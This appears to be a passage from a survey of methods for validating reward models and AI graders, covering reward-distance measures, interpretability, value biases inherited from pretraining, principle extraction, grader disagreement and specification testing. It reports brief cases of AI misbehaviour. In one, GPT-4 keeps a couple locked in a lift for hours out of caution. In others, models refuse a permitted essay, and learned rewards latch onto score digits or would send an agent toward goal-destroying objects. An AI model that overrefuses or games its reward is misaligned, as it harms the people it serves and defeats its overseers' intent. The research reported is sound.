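*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) argues that a goal can be much simpler than the behaviour that achieves it, which is one reason to expect inspecting the specification to work. In an example the paper borrows from Yudkowsky, a passenger being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city can't predict each turn, but can predict that they will arrive at the airport. However, the argument applies to goals, not to the networks that represent them, and a reward model built from a language model may be as large and as hard to read as the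 policy it trains.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Good behaviour by a policy is only indirect evidence that its reward is right. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a policy that behaves well under a wrong reward. People prefer A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The policy correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, even though people prefer B.

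Comparing the reward functions themselves avoids this, but comparing them number by number doesn't work, because very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and let γ be the discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts. Potential shaping changes a reward function R into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

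where action a leads from state s to state s′. Over a long run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which no policy can influence. The best policy therefore stays the same.

For example, suppose a person is either well or unwell, and a system receives a reward of 1 for each step that ends with her well. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 for "well" and 0 for "unwell".

| What happens to the person | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
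|---|---|---|---|
| She recovers | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| She stays well | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| She becomes unwell | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| She stays unwell | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The shaped reward gives the system no incentive to make people ill in order to cure them, although someone reading it might worry that it does. Making a well person ill and then curing her earns −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1, while leaving her well earns 0.

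Gleave and colleagues' measure, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes such differences first. It converts each reward function to a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are random states, A is a random action, and E is the average over them. If someone has added a potential, these averages subtract it again, which is why both reward functions in the table end up with the same last column. EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a chosen set of transitions and turns it into a distance:

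D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 when the canonical rewards rise and fall together exactly, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are exactly opposed. The two rewards in the table have a distance of 0 in canonical form, but without it they would have a correlation of about 0.71 and a distance of 0.38.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small enough EPIC distance limits the regret from optimising one reward function instead of the other, even in an environment that works differently. The guarantee weakens when the transitions used to compute the distance rarely include those the optimal policies make. They demonstrate the problem in a simulated maze with a reward function named Mirage, which equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal.

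| Transitions used for the comparison | Distance of a good learned reward from the true one | Distance of Mirage from the true one |
|---|---|---|
| From random actions | 0.036 | 0.017 |
| From an expert | 0.034 | 0.00005 |
| From a mixture of both | 0.026 | 0.397 |

Policies trained on the good learned reward scored −5.47 on average by the true reward, close to the −5.19 of policies trained on the true reward itself. Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4. Yet on transitions from random actions or from an expert alone, Mirage appeared better than the good learned reward. A distance computed on data that omits the maze's out-of-the-way spot can mislead, just as a test set that omits the wired faces can.

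### What STARC corrected

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) identifies two faults in EPIC. One is that EPIC's guarantee limits regret relative to the size of the rewards, when it should limit regret relative to the gap in return between the best and worst policies in the environment. If that gap is only 1 point, losing 1 point means losing everything at stake, however large the individual rewards are.

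EPIC also separates reward functions that are equivalent in practice. In the earlier joke example, one reward function gives more reward for smiles of pleasure and the other gives more for polite smiles, but both give the joke the same expected reward because the two kinds of smile are equally likely. If those smiles are the only outcomes, EPIC still puts the two reward functions at the maximum distance of 1.

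STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of measures with the form

d(R₁, R₂) = m(c(R₁) / n(c(R₁)), c(R₂) / n(c(R₂)))

The function c removes shaping and averages each reward over the next states that an action can lead to. Dividing by n, a measure of size, removes differences of scale, and m measures the remaining distance. A reward function whose canonical form is zero everywhere stays at zero. Skalse and colleagues prove that d is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They also prove that a small d is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, measured relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

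Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, and the STARC measure closest to it in design had a correlation of 0.856. In larger environments, the distance has to be estimated from samples, which is much less precise. In a simulated robot-arm task, a shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0 from it, but the estimate was about 0.90. The estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71. The estimates put the reward functions in the right order, but a single estimate of 0.90 would tell you little about how far apart two reward functions are.

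A STARC distance also depends on the environment. The two reward functions for the joke have a distance of zero in training, even though they disagree completely among people who only smile politely. Skalse and colleagues reply that developers can compute the distance in the environment where they plan to use the system. That is reasonable for a known environment, but validation is partly about situations that nobody anticipated. EPIC is somewhat better suited to those situations because it also compares rewards for transitions that never happen in training. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises this because a learned reward's outputs on such transitions are inaccurate. But a policy may later optimise those inaccurate outputs, which is a reason to include them in the comparison.

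All these measures need a second reward function for comparison, and designers who have to learn a reward function don't have the intended one. Researchers therefore use the measures mostly to test learning methods on tasks whose true reward is known. For instance, *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses EPIC to compare the true reward for a goal-reaching task with a reward from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text.

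Gleave and colleagues also suggest grouping learned reward functions by distance. They think larger groups are more likely to be correct because several methods reached a similar result. Such agreement is only weak evidence when the methods learn from the same data. Ten happiness recognisers trained on clips without mannequins could be very close together and all be wrong. A large distance between two reward functions is more useful because it usually means that at least one of them is wrong. The transitions where they differ most are good candidates for deciding cases.

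### Finding what the score depends on

Inspecting a reward function doesn't require a second one for comparison. Michaud and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their study is the first to apply neural network interpretability methods to reward functions. They trained the reward functions on correct labels from the true reward, so human labeling errors could not explain their findings.

In one task, an agent moves through a small grid to a goal block in one of two corners. The true reward is 1 if the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. The researchers made saliency maps, which show how strongly the learned reward responds to small changes in each pixel. It responded almost entirely to the image after the move, although the true reward also depends on the image before the move, which shows where the goal was. The researchers guessed that the network had learned a different rule, which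 gives 1 if no goal block is visible after the move and 0 otherwise. The two rules agreed in training because the goal vanished from view only when the agent covered it.

They then tested the guess from the saliency map on handmade images, which confirmed it. The network output nearly 1 with the goal removed, about 0 with two goals and the agent standing on one of them, and a negative number with many goals.

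Despite the wrong rule, policies trained on the learned reward did surprisingly well in a new environment with two goals, almost matching policies trained on the true reward. But Michaud and colleagues point out that if the environment contained an object that destroyed all the goals, the learned reward would lead the agent to go straight to it. Inspection revealed an error that wasn't apparent from the policies' behaviour in either environment, though someone still had to imagine the situation in which it would matter.

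In the video game Seaquest, the learned reward relied most on the part of the screen that displays the score. The network could predict the reward from changes in those digits without learning anything about the game.

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a saliency map treats every change in output as equally important, even though some changes affect behaviour more than others. For example, doubling all the rewards would leave the best policy unchanged despite the large change in output. Swapping the rewards of the two best states might completely change the behaviour while barely changing the output. They also warn that their methods can miss problems and give engineers a false sense of security.

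### Values left over from pretraining

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a reward model retains from the pretrained language model it is built on. The researchers studied ten leading open reward models from RewardBench, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

Their method, exhaustive token search, gives a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scores every token in the model's vocabulary as the answer, so it is certain to find the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tokens. In earlier work on two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while the Llama-based model gave them to versions of "Freedom".

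To see whether this was a general pattern, Christian and colleagues used 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They sorted the answers with a word list from psychology that separates agency (individual goals and success) from communion (relationships with other people). For the "best" questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the "worst" questions. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). The ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

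The reversal suggests that the scores reflect something like a value and not just a preference for certain words. A second word list, for moral concepts, gave less convincing results. The Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than the Gemma-based ones did for both the best and the worst thing, so the difference could just be one of vocabulary.

Christian and colleagues traced the cause in two steps. They first looked at the language models from which developers build such reward models, and found the same split in how probable each word was as an answer. To compare two language models across the whole vocabulary, they used the score

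½(p + q)(log q − log p)

where p is a token's probability under one model and q its probability under the other. The logarithms measure how much more likely the second model is to give that answer, and the average probability keeps out junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. If "Freedom" had a probability of 0.1 under Gemma and 0.4 under Llama, for example, its score would be 0.25 × ln 4, or about 0.35. In all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and the gap mostly grew with the size of the models.

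They then trained their own reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. When they varied the amount of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to overcome most of the gap. Reward models built from Qwen still differed from those built from Llama and Gemma after 100,000 comparisons.

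This is strong evidence about the cause, at least for the small models (2 and 3 billion parameters) that they trained. It is also a concrete example of partial identifiability. Preference data rarely determine whether love ranks above freedom, so reward functions with either ranking can fit the data, and the starting model influences which one training produces.

The study can't show which ranking is right, and neither is obviously a mistake. A team would need its own view of how its concept of well-being weighs independence against close relationships before it could call either model biased. Even without such a view, it could use the method to compare two reward models trained on the same data from different starting models. Where their rankings differ, the data probably didn't determine the ranking.

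The search is certain to find the top response only when answers are very short. The Llama and Gemma models share about 85,500 tokens, so there are more than seven billion possible two-token answers. For longer answers, the researchers used approximate searches, which can miss the top response, though they found similar patterns. A reward model's top one-word answer for the best thing is also little evidence of how it scores a paragraph of advice.

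### Probing for concepts

Other work looks for concepts inside the network. A reward model's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum, with weights w. *reward-lens* (2026), an open-source library, uses these weights to measure how much each part of the network adds to the score and how much the score changes along a concept's direction. A common way to find that direction is to subtract the average internal state for responses that lack the concept from the average for responses that have it. If the direction for politeness is v and w · v is 0.5, moving one unit in that direction raises the score by 0.5. The library's developers tried it on two widely used reward models, with about 695 pairs of responses each.

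The meaning of a number like this depends on whether v represents politeness. If the polite examples were also longer than the others, v would partly measure length. A direction labeled "honesty" may not match the designers' concept of honesty, and the network may not represent such concepts the way people do.

With sparse autoencoders, researchers don't have to choose the concepts beforehand. These small networks learn to rebuild a large set of internal values from a few active features, which a person or another model then tries to name. Movva and colleagues (2025) used one to find readable features in preference data. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports difficulty replicating those features with any of the sources of internal values or settings it tried. In that paper, GPT-5 named each feature from only five pairs of responses at a time. A readable name is therefore a hypothesis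 about a feature and needs its own test.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of a reward model's scores from concrete differences between higher-scoring and lower-scoring responses. Many earlier methods only test whether the model responds to attributes from a fixed list, such as correctness or clarity, so they can't find features outside the list. *RewardExplainer* tests each explanation by adding the feature it names to a response to see whether the score rises, and removing it to see whether the score falls. An explanation that passes both tests identifies something that affects the score, though other features may affect it too. Designers still have to decide whether that feature should affect the score.

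### Turning preferences into principles

The most readable kind of inspection starts from the preference data. In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by written principles. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse this by looking for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce judgements people have already made. If c is a list of at most n principles, the aim is to find the c that maximises

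agreement(original preferences, preferences of a model following c)

Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model sees a pair of responses and the annotator's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A clustering program groups similar principles.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the comparisons, deciding which response it favours or whether it is irrelevant.
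5. The program discards principles that don't help or that rarely apply, and ranks the rest by their correct votes minus their incorrect ones.

Findeis and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with known principles, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The procedure often recovered principles close to the originals. They then used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons labelled by people. GPT-4o agreed with those labels about as often without any principles as with them. High agreement is therefore poor evidence that the principles explain the choices, because the model would have made most of the same choices without them.

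Reversing every label gave a better test. GPT-4o matched only 27% of the reversed labels without principles, but it matched 66% of new ones when given principles extracted from 65 reversed comparisons. The principles therefore carried information about the data. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles.

A list of this kind can reveal a problem that would be hard to see in thousands of separate labels. If one of the best principles is "select the more assertive answer", the data may reward confidence instead of truth. But Findeis and colleagues describe the list as a lossy and non-unique compression of the data, so a different list might fit equally well.

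### Why readable principles don't fix the verdict

*Inverse Constitutional AI* depends on a language model to apply the principles. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) separates this step from the others and measures how much it matters. One model discovers the principles, an annotator model decides which response each principle favours, and an executor combines everything into a verdict. The executor can be a language model that reads the whole list or an explicit rule such as a majority vote.

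The same principles can produce opposite verdicts depending on the executor. In the comparison about the South African president, the wrong answer was also shorter and more confident. If the principles are to prefer accurate, shorter and more confident answers, a majority vote chooses the wrong answer by two to one. A priority vote, which follows the most reliable principle that applies, would choose the right answer if accuracy came first.

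Clifford and colleagues tested this on three sets of human preferences with six language models, using lists of up to 30 principles. Given the same principles, the language-model judge and the majority vote agreed on 73.4% of comparisons. Two methods with the same accuracy but unrelated errors would have agreed on about 53%, so the principles constrained the verdict, but in more than a quarter of cases they did not determine it.

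The researchers then refined the principles by dropping weak candidates early and rewriting mediocre ones using examples where they had succeeded or failed. Agreement rose to 78.4%, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the confidence intervals, about four points on each figure, overlap. The table shows how often each executor matched the human choices on new comparisons.

| Executor | Original principles | Refined principles |
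|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Many small decision trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Single decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the judge did better than every explicit rule. Clifford and colleagues suggest that it filled gaps in the list with its own preferences, so part of its accuracy didn't come from the principles. The refined list had fewer gaps to fill. Even with that list, the best executor matched only about two-thirds of the human choices, when guessing would match half. Inconsistency among annotators probably explains some of the remaining mismatches, but the principles can't fully account for how people chose.

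Writing down the executor as well would make the decision rule explicit. A small decision tree is easy to follow, but Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree that exactly reproduces a majority vote over d principles needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points, which is 16,384 for 29 principles. A priority vote needs only 59, but this vote ignores every principle below the first one that applies.

Even an explicit executor needs votes from a model, and models interpret the same principle differently. When two models agreed that an original principle applied to a comparison, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2% of the time. Refining the principles raised this only to 73.0%. Part of the disagreement is noise, since a single model agreed with itself on repeated runs only 80.5% of the time. Differences between models account for perhaps 8 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement, but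 the noise is also a problem for a team that wants a predictable specification.

The same applies to principles that designers write themselves, whose verdicts also depend on the grader. Clifford and colleagues recommend changing the executor or annotator model to find weak points before training. If either change alters a verdict, people should look at that comparison and revise the principles. In the South African president example, the team would have to decide whether brevity and confidence together can ever outweigh accuracy, and write the answer into the list.

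## What if the intended concept is ambiguous?

Sometimes the concept a team has in mind doesn't settle a case, so the team has no answer to write into its specification. A mismatch between the grader and a label in such a case isn't necessarily an error, because there may be no accepted verdict to match.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) distinguishes ambiguous instructions, which give too little context to tell what the speaker meant, from vague ones, which rely on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". For validation, it helps to distinguish four conditions, because a mismatch means something different in each.

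### Four kinds of unclear concept

"Happy" can mean cheerful at the moment or satisfied with one's life. A new father who has been up all night with a crying baby may be happy only in the second sense. If a grader returns "not happy" for him, the team can't call that an error until it has specified which meaning it intends. It can then accept the father as an ordinary test case.

A concept can also have a vague boundary. A man who says his car has done "about 60,000 miles" is honest if the true figure is 60,400 and dishonest if it is 90,000, but no single mileage separates the two. The team can label everything above 65,000 dishonest for a test, but a grader that switches at 66,000 has not learned the wrong concept. It would be mistaken if it accepted the claim at 80,000 miles and rejected it at 64,000, since that ordering is wrong wherever the boundary lies. Near a vague boundary, testers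 therefore learn more from comparing cases than from labelling each one separately.

Other cases are unsettled because nobody foresaw them. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that the rule-makers have not settled such questions because they did not anticipate them. When a child arrives with an electric toy car, someone has to weigh the child's pleasure against the peace of the park. The person whom a machine has altered to be content with very little is a similar case for the concept "happy". A grader's confident verdict on her settles a question that the designers had not settled, and a test can at most bring that question to their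 attention.

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), his reply to Hart, Lon Fuller questioned even the plain cases. He asked whether the rule against vehicles in the park would keep out a working army truck that local people wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but excluding it would do nothing to keep the park peaceful.

Finally, people can disagree about the proper use of a concept. W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) gives "democracy" and "art" as examples of words that people go on disputing even when they understand one another. People disagree in the same way about whether it is fair for a company to charge less in poorer countries, so a grader's score depends on whose labels the team uses. Writing down a definition would make the verdicts more predictable, but the team would be taking a side in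 the dispute.

### Entropy in a panel of graders

Unclear concepts tend to make graders disagree, and testers can measure disagreement without knowing the right verdict. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) uses methods from law to do this. In its opening example, GPT-4 operates a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human being come to harm. A couple wants to go down to the lobby during a deadly epidemic. GPT-4 keeps them locked in, even after sixteen imagined hours, with one of them in tears. It acknowledges that imprisonment could also count as harm, but ranks it below the risk of infection.

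He and colleagues measure disagreement by entropy. If p(y) is the share of graders that return verdict y, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Suppose four of five graders find that a response complies with a rule and one finds that it doesn't. The entropy of their verdicts is −0.8 × log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 × log₂ 0.2, or about 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits. A three-to-two split gives 0.97 bits, and a unanimous panel gives 0.

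The researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. Their test set was 5,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families graded the responses, taking one rule and one response at a time and answering yes or no.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one grader dissented in more than half of the conversations. The rule with the most disagreement required a response to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment. The graders disagreed on it in 94% of conversations, and the average entropy of 0.81 implies that they split three to two in about half of the conversations. A rule about respecting freedom of thought and religion caused disagreement in only 21%.

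Much of this disagreement may have little to do with the concept of equality. Most people ask chatbots for help with something like an email or a recipe. A soup recipe doesn't recognise a right to equality, so it breaks the rule if the grader applies the words strictly, but complies if the grader applies the rule only where equality comes up. He and colleagues note that training with written principles usually includes no check on whether a rule applies to the situation.

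### Telling the graders how to read

Judges use interpretive strategies to narrow the range of acceptable readings, and He and colleagues gave the graders twelve of these strategies as instructions. Under the narrow strategy, graders apply the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose. Under the broad strategy, they consider what a reasonable designer of the rule would have wanted it to achieve. The two strategies therefore lead to different answers about Fuller's truck. The other ten come from canons in *Reading Law*, a 2012 handbook by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. One is to treat a list in a rule as complete, and another is to assume that every word adds something.

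The table shows the average entropy for the five rules on which the panel had disagreed most.

| The response must... | No strategy | Lowest with a strategy | Highest with a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
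| show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Most strategies reduced disagreement, but none worked well for every rule. The broad strategy tied for the lowest entropy on the rule about assumptions about the user, but slightly raised entropy on the rule about human control. Strategies could also create disagreement about conversations on which the panel had agreed. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one of the twelve strategies reduced disagreement on the average disputed conversation by more than it increased disagreement on the average agreed one. Even an entropy of 0.40 is high, since a panel would have to split four to one on more than half of the conversations to reach it.

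Graders don't read a specification neutrally when it leaves the strategy out. Where the narrow and broad strategies led to opposite verdicts, all five graders matched the broad one more often when given no strategy. But on a rule against offending non-Western cultural traditions, most leaned towards the narrow one. Naming a strategy in the specification at least makes the choice visible.

### Rewriting the rule

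He and colleagues' second remedy was to change the text. For this test they used a single model as the grader and ran it under each of the twelve strategies, which gave twelve verdicts per response. They chose the five rules that divided those verdicts most and had a smaller model rewrite them. In one method, the smaller model saw three disputed conversations, proposed ten revisions at a time, and the program kept whichever revision had the lowest entropy. In the other, reinforcement learning trained the smaller model with the reward

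0.8 × (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 × similarity to the original wording

The best revisions reduced entropy to almost nothing on the 5,000 test conversations.

| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Respect privacy, reputation, family and property | Do not infringe upon them | 0.35 | 0.10 |
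| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.34 | 0.02 |

The first revision probably helps because it settles how to judge a response that never mentions torture. A soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, but it clearly doesn't condone it. The new rule is also weaker, since a response that describes torture neutrally might break the original rule but comply with the revision. The team would have to decide whether to allow such responses.

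They cannot rely on entropy to make the decision, because it is zero whether every verdict is "complies" or every verdict is "does not comply". A rule that no response could satisfy would score perfectly. Something close to this happened when the first method rewrote the rule about long-term risks to require at least one original "song or rhyme" promoting safety in every response. It is easy to agree on whether a response contains a song, and very few do. The smaller model had been instructed to keep the rule's core intent, but the program chose among the revisions by entropy alone.

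Seven people rated whether the revisions had changed the rules' meaning, from −1 (significantly changed) to 1 (mostly preserved). The revised song rule averaged −0.86. The revisions in the table all passed with a majority. He and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure improves consistency but doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent, and they recommend human review at the end.

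### Testing published specifications

*SpecEval* applies a minimum standard called three-way consistency to real documents: a company's model should satisfy the company's own specification according to the company's own grader. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 test prompts for each of 118 statements from three documents, and 16 models from six developers answered them. The table gives the results where a model from the company that wrote the document graded its own answers.

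| Document | Statements | Prompts | Three-way consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | 49 | 980 | 0.816 |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | 46 | 920 | 0.759 |
| Google's rules for Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot | 23 | 460 | 0.64 |

The 2026 *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* version of *SpecEval* reports gaps of up to 20% between providers. These scores aren't a reliable ranking, because each provider was judged against a different document and the researchers selected prompts to draw out both compliant and non-compliant answers. The scores also can't show whether a low result comes from the document, the answers or the grader.

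Two statements in OpenAI's document show how much depends on the wording. One calls for refusals of about a sentence, with a brief apology and no preaching. This is easy to grade, and the long, explanatory refusals of several non-OpenAI models clearly break it. The other requires the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to stick to generic advice and disclaim expertise. Nearly every model scored badly on it. In one example, the graders marked answers non-compliant for giving CPR instructions that could have saved the person's life. *SpecEval* concludes that the graders followed the statement's narrow wording and missed its intent. The rubrics in Model Spec Evals reduce this risk.

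Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, look for such defects on a much larger scale. They started from 3,307 values, such as "national sovereignty", that an earlier study had identified in Claude's conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. Language models then wrote requests in which any answer has to favour one value in the pair over the other. In one, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut costs by 50%, so doing the task as asked conflicts with what is good for the business. Further versions of each request favoured one value or the other, and the final set contained more than 300,000 distinct scenarios.

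Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the scenarios. For each value in a pair, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and each model's answer received the score of the description it matched. Disagreement on a scenario is the standard deviation of the models' scores on whichever value divides them more. Scores of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 from five models, for example, give about 1.8, and Zhang and colleagues count 1.5 or more as high. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

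To relate disagreement between models to the quality of a specification, they had three graders (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) check the answers of five OpenAI models against the April 2025 Model Spec. Each grader rated an answer "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous", and the answer failed if at least two graders chose "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". All five models failed in 0.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed little and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed a lot.

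If five different answers to the same scenario all fail, the text may permit no good answer, since otherwise at least one of the five should have been good. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which providing sensitive information would breach the safety rules and refusing would breach the principle "assume best intentions".

The link is real but weaker than it looks from the numbers. Hard requests could produce both disagreement and failure even under a faultless text. An "ambiguous" verdict counts as a failure, so the graders were partly measuring their own uncertainty about the text. Zhang and colleagues read some of the scenarios to confirm the defects but don't report what share of the 9.7% had one. Their method is therefore useful for choosing which clauses people should reread, but it doesn't count the defects in a document.

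Checking for disagreement between models also misses some problems. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a breach of the clauses on presenting any perspective, and compare the request to one for a tobacco company's business plan, which the document says the model should fulfil. In another scenario, a user asked how to build tools for self-defence. Some models only refused, while others also suggested safer alternatives. These responses were very different, but all complied with the document, which didn't rank one above the other. When a specification leaves such a choice open, a model's existing leanings can determine its response. Across the high-disagreement scenarios, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility and OpenAI models more often expressed efficiency.

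The graders disagreed with each other too. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, o3 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Their agreement beyond chance was only moderate (0.42 out of 1), and Zhang and colleagues report that most of the disagreements they checked came from different interpretations rather than oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 rated the answer compliant because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it non-compliant because leaving out two well-established theories made it less accurate. The document didn't make clear whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy.

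### Scoring an unsettled case

Suppose a man selling his car answers every question truthfully but doesn't mention that it was once in a crash. Of 100 people, 70 call him honest and 30 dishonest, and a grader gives "honest" a probability of 90%. How well the grader scores depends entirely on how the test treats cases where people disagree.

| Way of scoring | Result for this grader |
|---|---|
| Exclude the case | No score |
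| Accept either verdict | Pass |
| Match the distribution of human verdicts | Wrong by 20 percentage points |
| Require the system to ask | Fail, because it gave a verdict without asking |

**Excluding ambiguous cases** is the simplest approach. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes a similar practice in training, where developers keep an example only if enough graders agree on it. Exclusion makes sense for measuring how well a grader handles the clear part of a concept. But a policy trained against the grader will still produce ambiguous cases, and the grader will score them.

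Accepting several verdicts requires knowing which ones people find acceptable, and the usual labels don't record this. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare forced choice, in which a person must pick one verdict, with response sets, in which the person picks every verdict that seems reasonable. They connect the two by

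O = F E θ

Here θ gives the share of people who hold each response set on careful reflection, E is a matrix of their mistakes in reporting it, and F is a matrix of how they choose when allowed only one verdict. The result, O, is the distribution that testers see.

Very different opinions can produce the same O, even if nobody makes mistakes. If 70 people would accept only "honest" and 30 only "dishonest", the forced choices split 70 to 30. They split the same way if 50 people accept only "honest", 10 accept only "dishonest", and 40 accept both and divide evenly when forced to choose. But 30% of people would accept the verdict "dishonest" in the first case, and 50% would in the second. A "maybe" option would distinguish the two cases, as long as people chose it whenever they found both verdicts reasonable.

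Whether a team validates graders by forced choice or with response sets affects which grader it picks. The later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Graders selected by forced choice performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. But when several verdicts are accepted, a grader that switches at random between two of them gets full marks, although it would make a poor training signal.

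**Matching the distribution** penalises that grader, but it requires many labels. With five people, the standard error on a true share of 70% is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 5), or about 20 percentage points, which is as large as the grader's error in the example. With 100 people it is about 5 points. An average can also hide disagreement between groups about what the concept means. If everyone in one group says "honest" and everyone in another says "dishonest", a grader that returns 70% matches the overall share but represents neither group.

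**Requiring a clarifying question** works only for systems that can ask one, which excludes reward models. The test also needs clear cases where asking counts as a failure, or a system that always asks would get a perfect score. Someone must also be able to answer the question. The team can say which meaning of "happy" it intended, but it can't settle a public dispute about fairness.

It is therefore a mistake to use one method for a whole test set. When a concept has two meanings or a case was unforeseen, the evaluator should ask the designers what they intend. Near a vague boundary, either verdict should pass, provided the grader ranks the cases in the right order. For a contested concept, it is best to report agreement with each group separately and have the designers state which group's usage they are following.

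### When every grader makes the same mistake

Lower entropy shows that graders have become more consistent, but they may have converged on a misreading. If *SpecEval*'s diagnosis is right, this happened with the CPR answers, where the graders agreed with one another but missed the point of the clause.

Agreement would be strong evidence if the graders made their mistakes independently. Hossain and colleagues tested this on pairs of responses with known right answers. When n graders have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide roughly as much information as

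n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent graders. Ten graders, made from five open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and so counted as about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would have.

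Choosing graders from different companies didn't make their errors less correlated. The correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six frontier models raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. Still, a panel of the three strongest models was the most accurate by majority vote.

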